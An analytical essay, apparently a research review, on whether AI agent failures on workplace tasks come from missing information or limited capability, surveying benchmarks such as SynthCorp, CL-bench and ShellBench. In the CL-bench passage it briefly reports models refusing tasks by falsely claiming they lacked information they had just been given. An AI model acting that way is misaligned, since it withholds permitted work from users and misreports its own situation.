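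- *Insufficient context* means that the agent says it lacks some information and the information really is absent from its earlier steps.
- *Context miss* means that the agent says it lacks information that is actually there, or reaches a firm conclusion without citing support for it.

These definitions work well for an agent that reports its difficulties but badly for the flood claim. An agent that has read only the manual doesn't think anything is missing, so the check for insufficient context never begins. When an agent covers a gap with a confident guess, its failure can be labeled a context miss, even if the information never existed in its files. Both problems make missing information look rarer than it is.

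AgentScope's accuracy is also modest. When Bi and colleagues tested it on 303 traces, it named the right type of failure 42% to 46% of the time, depending on the model behind it, compared with 18% to 21% for a model asked to judge the whole trace at once. They made the test traces by inserting errors into successful runs, so the cause of each failure was known. Real failures are often messier. In one of their examples, a web agent retrieved too little information at an early step, later got stuck clicking the same page, and finally stopped because of a content filter. Human annotators had blamed the early step, though the agent could still have recovered from it.

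A plausible explanation of a failure can also fail to predict anything. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by running the same agent on new tasks. If the agent seemed to have failed because it computed a result but did not save it, the new task still required saving a file but changed the data, subject or format.

Of 94 explanations tested on at least three new tasks each, 48 described an error that recurred in none of the new tasks, and only 20 described one that recurred in at least two-thirds. The other 26 fell in between. An error that doesn't recur may still have caused the original failure, since agents make occasional slips. But one persuasive trace isn't enough reason for a company to rebuild its document system. Supplying the document that seemed to be missing and running the task again is much cheaper.

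### Traps in the design

Even a comparison that varies only the information can mislead if researchers keep only the tasks that the model can solve with full information. They might do this because the other tasks may be faulty. In the insurer's example, that filter would keep the 55 claims that the old model gets right with full information. Assuming that extra information never hurts, the old model would score 100% with full information and 30 out of 55 with partial information. Every remaining failure would seem to come from missing information, because the filter removed the 45 claims that the old model can't handle. The filter is fine for testing whether agents ask for help, but the result can't be used to estimate how much each cause matters.

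Giving an agent all the information it needs can also spare it the work of finding that information. When *BrowseComp-Plus* gave GPT-4.1 all the documents needed for each question, the model answered 93.49% correctly, compared with 14.58% when it had to use keyword search. The collection contained those documents in both conditions, but providing them directly spared the model from deciding what to search for, what to open and when to stop. GPT-5.5 later reached 83.1% on the same test by searching for itself, using Hsu and colleagues' improved keyword search. Better searching could therefore close most of the apparent information gap.

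The insurer has a similar choice. It can give the agent access to the shared folder, put the waiver in the prompt, or add a note saying that this claim falls within the 90 days. The note will probably produce the best score, but then the experiment no longer tests whether the agent can work that out itself.

Mistakes in the test material can make an agent look less or more capable than it is. Huang and colleagues used a reviewing agent to check their automatically built tasks for faults. In 220 of 1,451 construction rounds, it found that the instructions left out a rule needed to solve the task, and in 51 it found that the environment revealed the solution. An experimenter who missed these faults would have counted the first group as failures of capability and the second as successes.

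More information usually means more text, and long inputs can distract a model. In *Split the Labor* (2026), a system that judged sources scored 0.534 with strictly more information and 0.587 with less, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The extra information may have misled the model, or the added length may have distracted it, and the experiment couldn't separate the two. A fair control would replace the extra information with the same amount of uninformative text.

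Tasks that are far too easy or too hard won't reveal much. If an agent already gets 98% right with partial information, full information can add at most two percentage points. If a task is beyond the model, the gain is zero, although the missing fact may become essential once the model improves. The insurer should include claims of varied difficulty and publish all four success rates to show where there was room to improve.

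It also needs enough of them. For n independent tasks in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is:

√[Σ S(1 − S) / n], summed over the four cells

With 100 claims per cell, the insurer's 20-point interaction has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 37 points. With 50 claims per cell, the interval runs from −5 to 45, which includes zero, so the interaction might not exist. Using the same claims in every cell usually narrows the interval, because a claim that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

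Published comparisons can be smaller than this. Huang and colleagues had 18 matched trials for each agent, so their lowest failure rate, 22%, is compatible with a true rate between roughly 9% and 45%. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) compares two methods of repairing programs for AI chips, each with two models. One method led by 22.2 points with the first model and 18.5 with the second. The gains are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that there were 27 programs and that the difference between the two leads comes from only one of them.

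Finally, missing information can be hard to separate from weak reasoning because the same omission affects some models more than others. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements for writing travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. They left some out of each prompt and checked whether the models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The strongest model they compared, o3-mini, did so about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3.

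One model may infer a requirement that another has to be told. If the new model in the insurer's table does better with partial information, it may reason better about what it sees, or it may guess more of what the insurer left out. Both are gains in capability, but they have different limits. Models in the study inferred 70.7% of unstated formatting requirements but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as a warning that applies only in certain weather. The flood waiver is also conditional, and no model could infer it from the manual alone.

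A company also can't rely on an agent to keep guessing an unstated requirement correctly. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that, for 5.9% of unstated requirements, accuracy fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. If an insurer left out a rule because its agent already seemed to follow it, the agent could stop following it after the next update.

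## Experiments that add or remove information

Researchers have run versions of the insurer's experiment on office work, database questions and software. The effects of adding information range from nothing measurable to about 17 percentage points, depending heavily on whether the agent could have found the information itself.

### GDPval with shorter prompts

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, tests how well models do work that people are paid for. It covers 44 occupations, all done mostly on a computer, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

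Other professionals in the same occupation grade the work. They see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled submissions, then rank the submissions. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognisable habits, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name.

GDPval normally tests models in something close to the full-information condition. The prompt supplies the context, and graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. A later *GDPval* poster reports that the best of the newer models matched or beat the professionals in roughly 74% of comparisons, but somebody had already worked out what each job required and put it in the prompt.

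To see how much this help matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average and had experts grade GPT-5's work again. GPT-5 did worse, which they attribute to its trouble working out the context. They don't give the size of the drop in their text.

The shorter prompts no longer explained where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem or how to format the result in detail. A model can't guess that a client wants one page per region unless the prompt or files say so. However, it can find a figure by opening the files, and a good accountant shouldn't need to be told how to approach an audit. The lower score therefore reflects weak searching and weak professional judgment as well as missing information, much like the unsearched folder in the flood case.

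In another experiment in the same paper, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 general instructions to check its work, for instance by converting each file to images and looking for text that ran off the page. The instructions contained no facts about any task, yet they eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs and raised its win rate by five points. Since a prompt can evidently improve the work without adding information about the job, cutting a prompt can presumably make the work worse for reasons other than lost information.

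Patwardhan and colleagues also report no attempts by professionals who had only the short prompts, so the test can't show whether a competent newcomer would have struggled just as much. They used an earlier version of the task set, which rules out a direct comparison with the main scores. GPT-5 is also now an old model. A current one might infer more of what the prompts left out, or it might still fail where the missing information is impossible to guess.

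### Four levels of access in SynthCorp

*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the insurer's table, testing three models with four levels of access to company data. The researchers, at Google, create artificial companies by simulating business events day by day and letting each event change the company's records. For example, when a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on the third day, the simulation adds a column to the sales table, leaves an old copy of the table behind and produces a memo about the new menu. A hidden log of these events helps the researchers check the right answers.

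They built seven such companies and 256 tasks that each require a database query. One task asks an agent to rank a bank's districts by "Net Deposit Inflow". No table defines that term, but a codebook defines it as credits minus debits, excluding loans and interest. An agent that doesn't find the codebook can still write a query that runs without errors but ranks the districts wrongly.

The four settings differ in what the model can see and do:

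- With *structure only*, the model gets the question and a description of every table and its columns. It writes one query and can retry once if the database returns an error.
- With *one document*, it also gets the document that a keyword search ranks highest.
- With *search tools*, an agent can look through the tables, documents and glossary over many steps, and try out queries.
- With *files*, an agent has the same material as ordinary files and searches it from a command line.

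Zhang and colleagues ran each task three times in every setting. The standard errors of these averages are between 1.7 and 3 points.

| Model | Structure only | One document | Search tools | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (small, open weights) | 33.3% | 42.3% | 54.6% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (large, open weights) | 41.9% | 56.2% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (proprietary) | 54.6% | 71.2% | 86.6% | 88.8% |

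Adding the single document is the cleanest test of information, because nothing else changed. It raised Gemma's score by 9 points, DeepSeek's by 14 and Opus's by 17, and added at most 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to the prompt. Search tools added another 12 to 20 points, but they also let the agent take many steps, look at the results of a query and correct its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an agent that could do all this without documents, so we can't tell how much of the second gain came from access to documents and how much from extra attempts.

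Whether better access or a better model matters more depends on which models the company is choosing between. Gemma gained 21.3 points from search tools. Replacing Gemma with Opus while keeping structure-only access gained the same amount. Making both changes gained 53.3 points, about 11 more than the two separate gains combined, so the two changes interact, as in the insurer's table. Between DeepSeek and Opus, however, access matters far more. Opus led DeepSeek by only 10 to 15 points in every setting, while search tools added 35 points for DeepSeek and 32 for Opus.

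Opus's lead over Gemma grew from 21 points with structure only to 42 with files, while its lead over DeepSeek shrank slightly, from 12.7 points to 11.1. These results only partly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the frontier model's lead over the open-weight models widens once the models can search. A model may need a certain level of search skill to benefit from good access, and gain little from skill beyond that, but three models are too few to tell.

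The simulated music store shows most clearly what happens when a model lacks a fact. When given only the structure, the three models scored 16.7%, 14.3% and 15.5%, so the most capable model had no advantage. Of the store's 28 tasks, 24 require a document, so a model that solved only the other four would score 14.3%. Once the models had the files, their scores rose and spread out to 50.0%, 85.7% and 94.0%.

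The music store is an extreme case, however. Across all seven companies, Zhang and colleagues classify 205 of the 256 tasks as requiring evidence from documents or the catalogue. Opus solved about 140 tasks per run with structure only. Even if these included all 51 tasks outside that category, Opus still solved at least about 89 tasks classified as requiring such evidence. It may have inferred some of the rules from column names, or some of the tasks may not have needed the evidence. Either way, a task can sometimes be solved without the source it is classified as requiring.

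An extra document doesn't always help either. In the logistics company, Gemma's score fell from 66.7% to 47.4% with the document, DeepSeek's fell from 77.2% to 63.2%, and Opus's fell by about two points. With only 19 tasks and standard errors of around ten points, chance could explain much of this. But the document may also have misled the models. For 64% of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues generated, the documents or glossary contained an outdated version of a fact that the task required.

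With files available, many of the remaining failures came from how answers were presented rather than missing information. In 56% of its failed runs, Opus calculated the right numbers but presented them differently from the reference answer, for instance with names instead of identification codes. If such runs count as correct, Opus reaches 94% and DeepSeek 90%.

Other failures were more serious. One question was about a retail chain's loyalty scheme as of 21 August. An update five days later overwrote the members' levels in the main table, but another table kept the history. Opus used the main table in all 12 runs and counted 880 Bronze members when the correct number was 826. The history table appeared in its search results in two runs, but Opus didn't query it. The first version of the reference answer contained the same error, and the researchers' system used the hidden log to correct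 it. A human reviewer without that log could easily have approved the wrong answer.

SynthCorp is a good test of access to records but not of unwritten knowledge, because Zhang and colleagues keep a question only if the company's data, documents or catalogue contain the evidence needed to answer it. In 91% of cases, a required fact names the exact table, column or code that the agent should use, which real memos rarely do. The results suggest what an insurer might gain by opening the closed mailbox, but not by finding out about a waiver that the manager announced in a meeting.

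BIRD (2023), an earlier database benchmark, included a human-written note with each question giving any outside knowledge it required, such as the meaning of loan status "D". The model only had to use facts that a person had already found. SynthCorp's bank has the same basic structure as a bank in BIRD, but the agent has to find the definitions itself. On those 26 tasks, one retrieved document added 8 to 12 points and search tools added 23 to 28, compared with structure only.

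### Guide files for coding agents

Software developers have tried to supply missing context by writing it down. By early 2026, more than 60,000 public code repositories had a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for AI agents about the project's layout, conventions and test commands. Three studies from that year tested whether these files help.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, the independent researcher Prakhar Khatri tested two coding agents on 17 real tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 of the tasks, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, attempted all 17. Each agent worked under three conditions: without a guide, with the full guide in its instructions, and with a set of topic files that it could choose to open. The agents attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 288 runs. A run passed only if its code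 passed all of the project's own tests for the change, which the agent couldn't see.

| Agent | No guide | Full guide | Files on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 55.6% (25 of 45) |
| Codex | 58.8% (30 of 51) | 56.9% (29 of 51) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

With the full guide, one agent passed one more run than it did with no guide, and the other passed one fewer. But the study would probably have missed a moderate benefit. Agents either always passed or always failed most tasks, regardless of what they were given to read, so those tasks couldn't show an effect. Khatri estimates that an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

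Khatri also examined four near misses, in which the agent's code failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. This seems clearly right in one case, where the agent built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug. It is more debatable in another, where the project's tests required a program to refresh its login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri calls this a poor design choice, but it could equally be the maintainers' preference, which one sentence would have conveyed. His follow-up test tried only the existing guides, which didn't rescue the task, and he leaves open whether a note written for the task would have worked.

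Even apart from its size, the study is weak evidence against the value of unwritten knowledge. The guides were written down and short, at 248 to 1,236 words, and the agents could read the code, which showed them much of what they needed. In two of the three repositories, the topic files were roughly 10 and 18 times as long as the guide, but an automatic tool had generated them, so they were probably full of things a capable agent could see for itself.

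One piece of information did seem to change how Claude worked. The guide for a compiler called opshin included a warning that a colleague would give a newcomer: the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without it, Claude ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt. That fell to 2.44 with the full guide and 1.67 with the files on demand, and in both cases Claude finished about 24% sooner. Khatri found this pattern afterwards, in only five tasks, so it may not hold up.

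*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 138 tasks from 12 little-known repositories and four pairings of agent and model. Guides written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4 points on average, and guides written by the agents themselves lowered it by about 2 points. Neither change was distinguishable from chance, but the gap between the two kinds of guide was just statistically significant (p = 0.038).

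The agents responded to the guides. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a guide mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helped raise the average cost of a task by more than 20% when they used their own guides. But this extra work didn't produce noticeably more working code, and overviews of the repository didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

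A plausible explanation is that the guides repeated what the agents could already read, since the agents wrote them from the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by generating the guides, deleting all other documentation and rerunning three of the four pairings. The agents' guides then raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' guides. The gain was small, presumably because the agents could still read the code.

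Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a more favourable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*. They had Codex attempt 124 small changes in ten repositories, with and without the developers' guide. With the guide, Codex took 29% less time and produced 17% less output on the median task. However, they didn't test whether the code was correct, and they inspected 50 of the results only to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

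The studies conflict less than they appear to. Lulla and colleagues measured speed, so their result is compatible with guides making no difference to correctness. With a guide, their agent wrote less text, but the total amount of text processed, including everything the agent read, was about 1% higher for the median task, so speed and cost can move in different directions. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which counts against Khatri's suggestion that earlier studies disagreed because each used only one family of agents. The type of task is a more likely explanation, since Lulla and colleagues limited theirs to changes of at most 100 lines in five files.

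### A better description of the task

The most useful result for this question is in an appendix to the same paper by Gloaguen and colleagues. Many of the problem descriptions from the small projects were too vague for a fair test, so the researchers had a language model write a fuller description of each task. They gave the model the original report and the accepted solution, and asked it to specify the required behaviour precisely without revealing the solution.

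This procedure was checked on SWE-bench, an established set of real software problems. Without any guide file, GPT-5.2 solved 57.0% of the problems from the original descriptions and 70.8% from the new ones, a gain of about 14 percentage points. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, rose from 30.3% to 46.9%, a gain of about 17 points. Adding an automatically written guide changed the scores by between −4 and +2 points with either description.

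Some of that gain may come from hints. A writer who has seen the solution will tend to mention what mattered, even when trying not to reveal the answer. The insurer would have the same problem if it asked someone who knew about the waiver to describe the flood claim "neutrally". Still, the result suggests that an exact account of what the change must do helps much more than a general introduction to the project.

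These fuller descriptions also weaken the case against guide files. All 138 tasks in the main comparison had them, so the agents already had much of the information that a vague request would have left out. Lulla and colleagues likewise generated their task descriptions from the accepted changes. A guide might be more useful to an agent that receives a short, hurried request.

### Which additions helped

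The effect of adding or removing information seems to depend on whether the agent could get it another way. For example, removing SynthCorp's ready-made glossary changed accuracy by less than three points in the files setting, because the stronger models found the same definitions in the original documents.

| Added information | Could the agent already get it? | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
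| One company document (Zhang and colleagues) | No | +9 to +17 points |
| Precise task description (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Mostly no | +14 and +17 points |
| Developers' guide to a repository (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Partly | +2.4 points, possibly chance |
| Agent's own guide (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Yes | −0.5 and −2 points, possibly chance |
| Glossary alongside its source documents (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Less than 3 points |

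Definitions, exceptions and exact requirements helped a lot when the agent had no other way to get them. Summaries of material the agent could open helped little or not at all, and sometimes cost more. These results favour a narrower version of the information argument than its advocates usually make. A company that responds to poor results by having an agent summarise all its files is mostly paying for text the agent could have read anyway.

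None of these experiments supplied knowledge that nobody had recorded. The developers' guides come closest, but the developers wrote them for every future task, before anyone knew what would go wrong. A more direct test would start with failed tasks. Researchers could ask an experienced colleague which fact would have prevented each failure, add only that fact and run the agent again. They could also give the same fact to a skilled newcomer to see whether they needed it too.

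## Failures when the needed information is available

Agents also fail when they have all the information they need, like the one that read the flood waiver and still applied the 30-day rule. To measure how often this happens, researchers put all the necessary information in the prompt or in files the agent can open. Missing information then can't explain a failure unless the test is faulty.

### Tasks with all the knowledge supplied

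Dou and colleagues built CL-bench to measure *context learning*, the ability to learn new facts or rules from supplied material and apply them to a task. Experts wrote 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks based on them. The material includes the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product and the readings from an experiment. Each set and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work. The material averages 10,400 tokens and goes straight into the prompt, so the model doesn't need to search for it.

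The experts invented the knowledge, altered real knowledge or chose obscure subjects, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. Without the material, GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks. With it, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, the highest share among the ten models, which averaged 17.2%. GPT-5.1 therefore needed the material for nearly every task it solved, but it still failed more than three-quarters of the tasks when it had the material.

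In one task, a model has to turn a request into commands for a fleet of delivery drones, using the fleet's manual. The user wants drone D-998 to carry hazardous goods to sector 4 in gusting wind and names a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the manual contains no such command and refused to use it. But its safe alternative left out the airspace request the manual requires and did not specify the drone or the sector. It met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

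Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored something in the material in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied something in 62%, often both in the same answer. Stronger models ignored less than weaker ones, but every model misapplied something in 60% to 66% of its failed answers. In a few cases the model refused to answer, typically claiming that it lacked information it had just received. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

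The kind of work mattered more. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that involved finding and applying explicit legal provisions. All the models did worse at giving legal advice, which requires judging evidence and deciding whose interests are at stake. They did worst when they had to discover a rule from data or work inside a simulation. An agent that can follow a claims manual may still struggle to work out an unwritten practice from 200 past decisions.

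Progress on CL-bench has been slow by the standards of the field. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that GPT-5.4 took the lead in May 2026 with 27.9%. The GPT-6 models came later and may do much better. *CL-bench Life* (2026), by the CL-bench group, uses everyday records such as group chats and personal archives instead of expert documents. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks.

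Training can improve a model's ability to use the information it is given. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on practice tasks made from altered public documents. Its score on the CL-bench tasks based on public documents rose from 9.0% to 14.1%, and it gained even more on tasks based on fictional material, which looked less like its training data. The model was given the same information in the tests before and after training, so the gains came entirely from improved capability.

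### Requirements scattered through the material

CL-bench scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Tasks have 16.6 yes-or-no requirements on average, and an answer must meet every one to pass. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026), examined what the failed answers had missed. GPT-5.1, at medium effort, met 76% of the individual requirements but passed only 22.55% of the tasks.

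They separated requirements about an answer's content from requirements about how it has to behave. One of their examples asks a model to log anomalies in a stream of events. Finding the missing event is a content requirement. But the documentation also requires the log to carry the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" when a reserved event number is skipped, so a model that finds the gap and labels it "missing_id" fails. The flag rule is a *local specification*, a rule for what counts as an acceptable result that appears in the supplied material but not in the request. An insurer's manual might likewise require every refusal letter to state the deadline for an appeal.

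Zhong and colleagues classified 55.4% of the 31,592 requirements as specifications, 22.6% as content, and the rest as ambiguous. They traced 95.5% of the specifications to the task or its material, where most were stated outright, but only 23.3% could be inferred from the request alone. In 75.3% of the 281 tasks that failed by exactly one requirement, the missed requirement was a specification.

The 281 tasks are only about a fifth of the failures, although Zhong and colleagues describe most failures as near-misses. GPT-5.1 missed about 7,600 requirements in all, or roughly five per failed task. It met 76.7% of the specification requirements and 73.4% of the content requirements. From these rates, specifications made up about 54% of everything it missed, which is almost exactly their share of the requirements. So the model isn't unusually bad at following local rules, but there are a lot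 of them, and missing them is usually the reason an otherwise complete answer fails.

The researchers then tried twelve existing methods for improving answers. Some search or reorganise the material, and others have the model criticise its draft or check it against its own checklist. The best method scored 0.78 points higher than simply giving GPT-5.1 the full text, and most scored lower.

The failure of the search methods is not very surprising, because the whole text was already in the prompt and a search could only leave parts of it out. It was also likely to leave out text the model needed, such as a rule about log formats, which doesn't resemble a question about anomalies. This doesn't count against search in a company with a million documents, where an agent could read almost none of them without it.

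The paper reports results for all 1,899 tasks, but most of the twelve scores match whole numbers of passes out of 300, both overall and within each category. If the researchers used a sample of 300, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and a method that helped by three or four points could easily have appeared not to help.

Their own method has four steps:

1. The model reads the task and the material and lists the specifications that an acceptable answer must meet.
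2. It writes an answer with the list in front of it.
3. A checker, which is the same model with different instructions, marks each item on the list as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated.
4. The model repairs the violations.

The model never receives the official requirements. The method raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, Qwen3.5-27B's by 5.3 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 6.2 points. Three annotators compared 100 of the rescued answers with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new answer in 96 cases.

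Zhong and colleagues also removed or altered parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Method (GPT-5.1, medium effort) | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 22.55% |
| Answer, check and repair, with no list | 24.32% |
| Answer several times and take a majority vote | 24.12% |
| Answer first, then list, check and repair | 23.67% |
| List, then answer | 26.09% |
| List, answer, check and repair | 28.14% |
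| List written for a different task, then answer | 19.80% |

The list has to come first and fit the task. A list from a different task produced worse results than no list. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain, because a majority vote generated slightly more text than the full method but improved results less than a third as much. The full method still generates nearly five times as much text as a direct answer and takes three times as long.

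The full method's score is probably inflated, because the model saw ten example lists from other CL-bench tasks before listing specifications, and these could have taught it what CL-bench's markers tend to look for. Without the examples, the full method scored 26.67%, which is still a gain of about four points. An insurer could also write its own examples.

### Why both sides can claim this result

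One argument that information is the main limit is that GPT-5.1 did better as soon as its instructions spelled out what the answer needed, even though its weights stayed the same. About three-quarters of the specifications were missing from the request. In the essay that divides a task into specification, context and solver, this would count as a failure of specification. The result also fits the gains that Gloaguen and colleagues got from precise task descriptions. If a manager puts the appeal deadline in the prompt, the model doesn't have to find it.

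Someone who blames capability can reply that the model received no new information, since it wrote the list itself from text it already had. A careful employee who reads a manual before writing a refusal letter notices the rule about appeals without a reminder to make a list. When GPT-5.1 still missed a requirement after all four steps, the requirement was on its own list 83% of the time. In those cases, the model had identified the rule and checked its answer against it, but the answer still broke the rule.

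That 83% may be slightly too low, because a list could cover a requirement only vaguely. The model's lists had a strong match for 61% of the official requirements and a partial match for another 33%. GPT-5.1 met 89% of the requirements with a strong match and 75% of those with a partial match, so some of the remaining misses may come from list items too vague to help.

In the notation S(m, i), neither the model m nor the information i changed. The gain came from the harness, which made the model do the work in a better order. If capability includes finding and applying the rules in supplied material, as it does here, the original failures were due to limited capability. But the remedy could still be either a person who knows the rules and states them or a better procedure for extracting them. The gain was also limited, since GPT-5.1 still failed 72% of the tasks after listing, checking and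 repairing.

### When the workspace grows

CL-bench gives the model a few thousand words and requires one answer. An agent at work has to collect its material over many steps, and the amount it has to handle keeps growing. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested how this affects an agent by giving it the same job in larger and larger workplaces.

The researchers used 15 tasks, such as collecting the dates of a student's final exams from course pages and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. A program generated the courses, announcements and messages, along with distractions and odd cases such as a course without an exam, so the researchers could enlarge the environment without changing the instructions. They measured its size by the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything relevant, and ran 75 versions at each of seven sizes.

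| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some of the decline is due to limited context windows. Claude could take in 200,000 tokens at once and DeepSeek 130,000, and when the material exceeded the limit, the harness dropped the oldest part. But Gemini could take in about a million tokens, and its score still fell from 64.0% to 17.3%.

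A larger environment can also contain more work, since more courses mean more exams to enter, and one wrong date fails the run. Suppose the largest version consisted of 32 parts, each as hard as the smallest version, and errors were independent. An agent that gets one part right 96% of the time would get all 32 right only 27% of the time (0.96³²), even without any lapse in attention. That could account for much of Claude's decline. But this calculation is only a rough guide, because by the same method GPT-5.2 would almost never succeed, and it succeeded 21.3% of the time.

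The agents' behaviour gives better evidence that something else went wrong. They made more tool calls as the environment grew to about 96,000 tokens, but beyond that the number levelled off even though there was more to read. Zeng and colleagues also saw agents forget earlier instructions and slightly alter facts as they copied them. An agent that stops searching too early leaves the same trace as one whose company never recorded the answer, so someone has to check the folders the agent didn't open to tell the two apart.

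These models are from late 2025, and newer ones are almost certainly better at long jobs. A better harness can also remove some of the difficulty. Zeng and colleagues found that agents succeeded substantially more often when the harness cleared out old results, kept notes, or let the agent process data with a program instead of reading all of it.

Agents have similar trouble with work spread over several applications. *MyPCBench* (2026) tested six models on 184 personal errands, all on one fictional person's computer. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 55.4% of them perfectly. On errands that involved seven or more applications, GPT-5.5 completed 4.5% and the other non-Claude models completed none.

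### ShellBench's everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of this kind for current models. It bases its 100 tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The tasks are personal chores rather than professional work, but the workspaces resemble those in an office. The median workspace has 188 files, including emails, receipts, spreadsheets and outdated records that contradict newer ones. Nineteen models attempted the tasks in up to five harnesses and at three levels of effort, for 84,600 attempts in total. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%. The best result at a single level of effort was 66.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting.

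One task asks for a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but according to an email it is hosting a private party that evening. Another has a free table, but at the wrong branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, despite the kind of stale and conflicting records that people expect to cause failures. Only 220 attempts passed, because the task also asked which files had settled the budget and the timing, and 518 attempts got only that part wrong.

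If the marking had ignored file names, 87% of the attempts would have passed instead of 26%. The stricter score seems rather pedantic for a dinner, but it isn't for a flood claim, because an examiner who sees "approved under the March waiver" can open the waiver and check it. If the agent writes only "approved", the examiner has to redo the search or take the agent's word for it.

Other tests show the same gap between mostly right and entirely right. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which has 615 questions based on business cases, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% under standard marking and 50.9% when only a complete answer counted. On MyPCBench, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% of the available marks but completed 55.4% of errands perfectly. People who quote different figures for the same agent can easily seem to disagree about its ability when they are only using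 different marking standards.

Strict marking also magnifies grading mistakes, because wrongly failing one requirement is enough to fail the whole attempt. A language model graded 90 of the ShellBench tasks, and Koc and colleagues had people regrade a sample of its decisions without seeing the model's grades. The annotators agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so perhaps one in five of the requirements it marked as failed had been met. The true success rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

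The repeated attempts are better evidence of why agents fail than the averages are. Each agent tried each task three times at each level of effort, starting from the same files. GPT-6 Astra passed at least once in 75.1% of these sets of three and passed all three times in 48.8%, so in 26.3% of sets it passed some attempts and failed others. In those sets, it had the information every time and was evidently able to do the task. The results varied with whether the agent happened to open the right file, remember the instruction or check its work, though some of the variation may also come from the marker. A company that examines one such failure might conclude that its agent needs more documents or a better model, when the failure may have been bad luck.

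### The same tasks with newer models

If a newer model succeeds where an older one failed on the same task with the same information, the information must have been good enough. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, allows this comparison on paid work. It measures how often an agent, given the client's brief and files from a real freelance project, produces a result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

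At least 38.8% of the projects must therefore have gone from failure to success. For those projects, the brief and files contained enough for an acceptable result, and the earlier agent failed because it couldn't use them. The only other explanation is that the newer model guessed details the client had left out. That may have happened sometimes, but details a model can guess are hardly what people mean by missing context.

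We can't tell whether the 58.7% of projects that still fail do so because their briefs lack something important or because the work is too hard for Claude Fable 5.2. The fact that professionals finished these projects doesn't prove the briefs were sufficient, because some of the professionals may have been able to ask the client questions.

For projects like these, *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* was wrong to guess that a much smarter model would do only slightly better with the same context. The guess may still hold for that essay's example of board slides, because what the directors heard last time is not in any brief.

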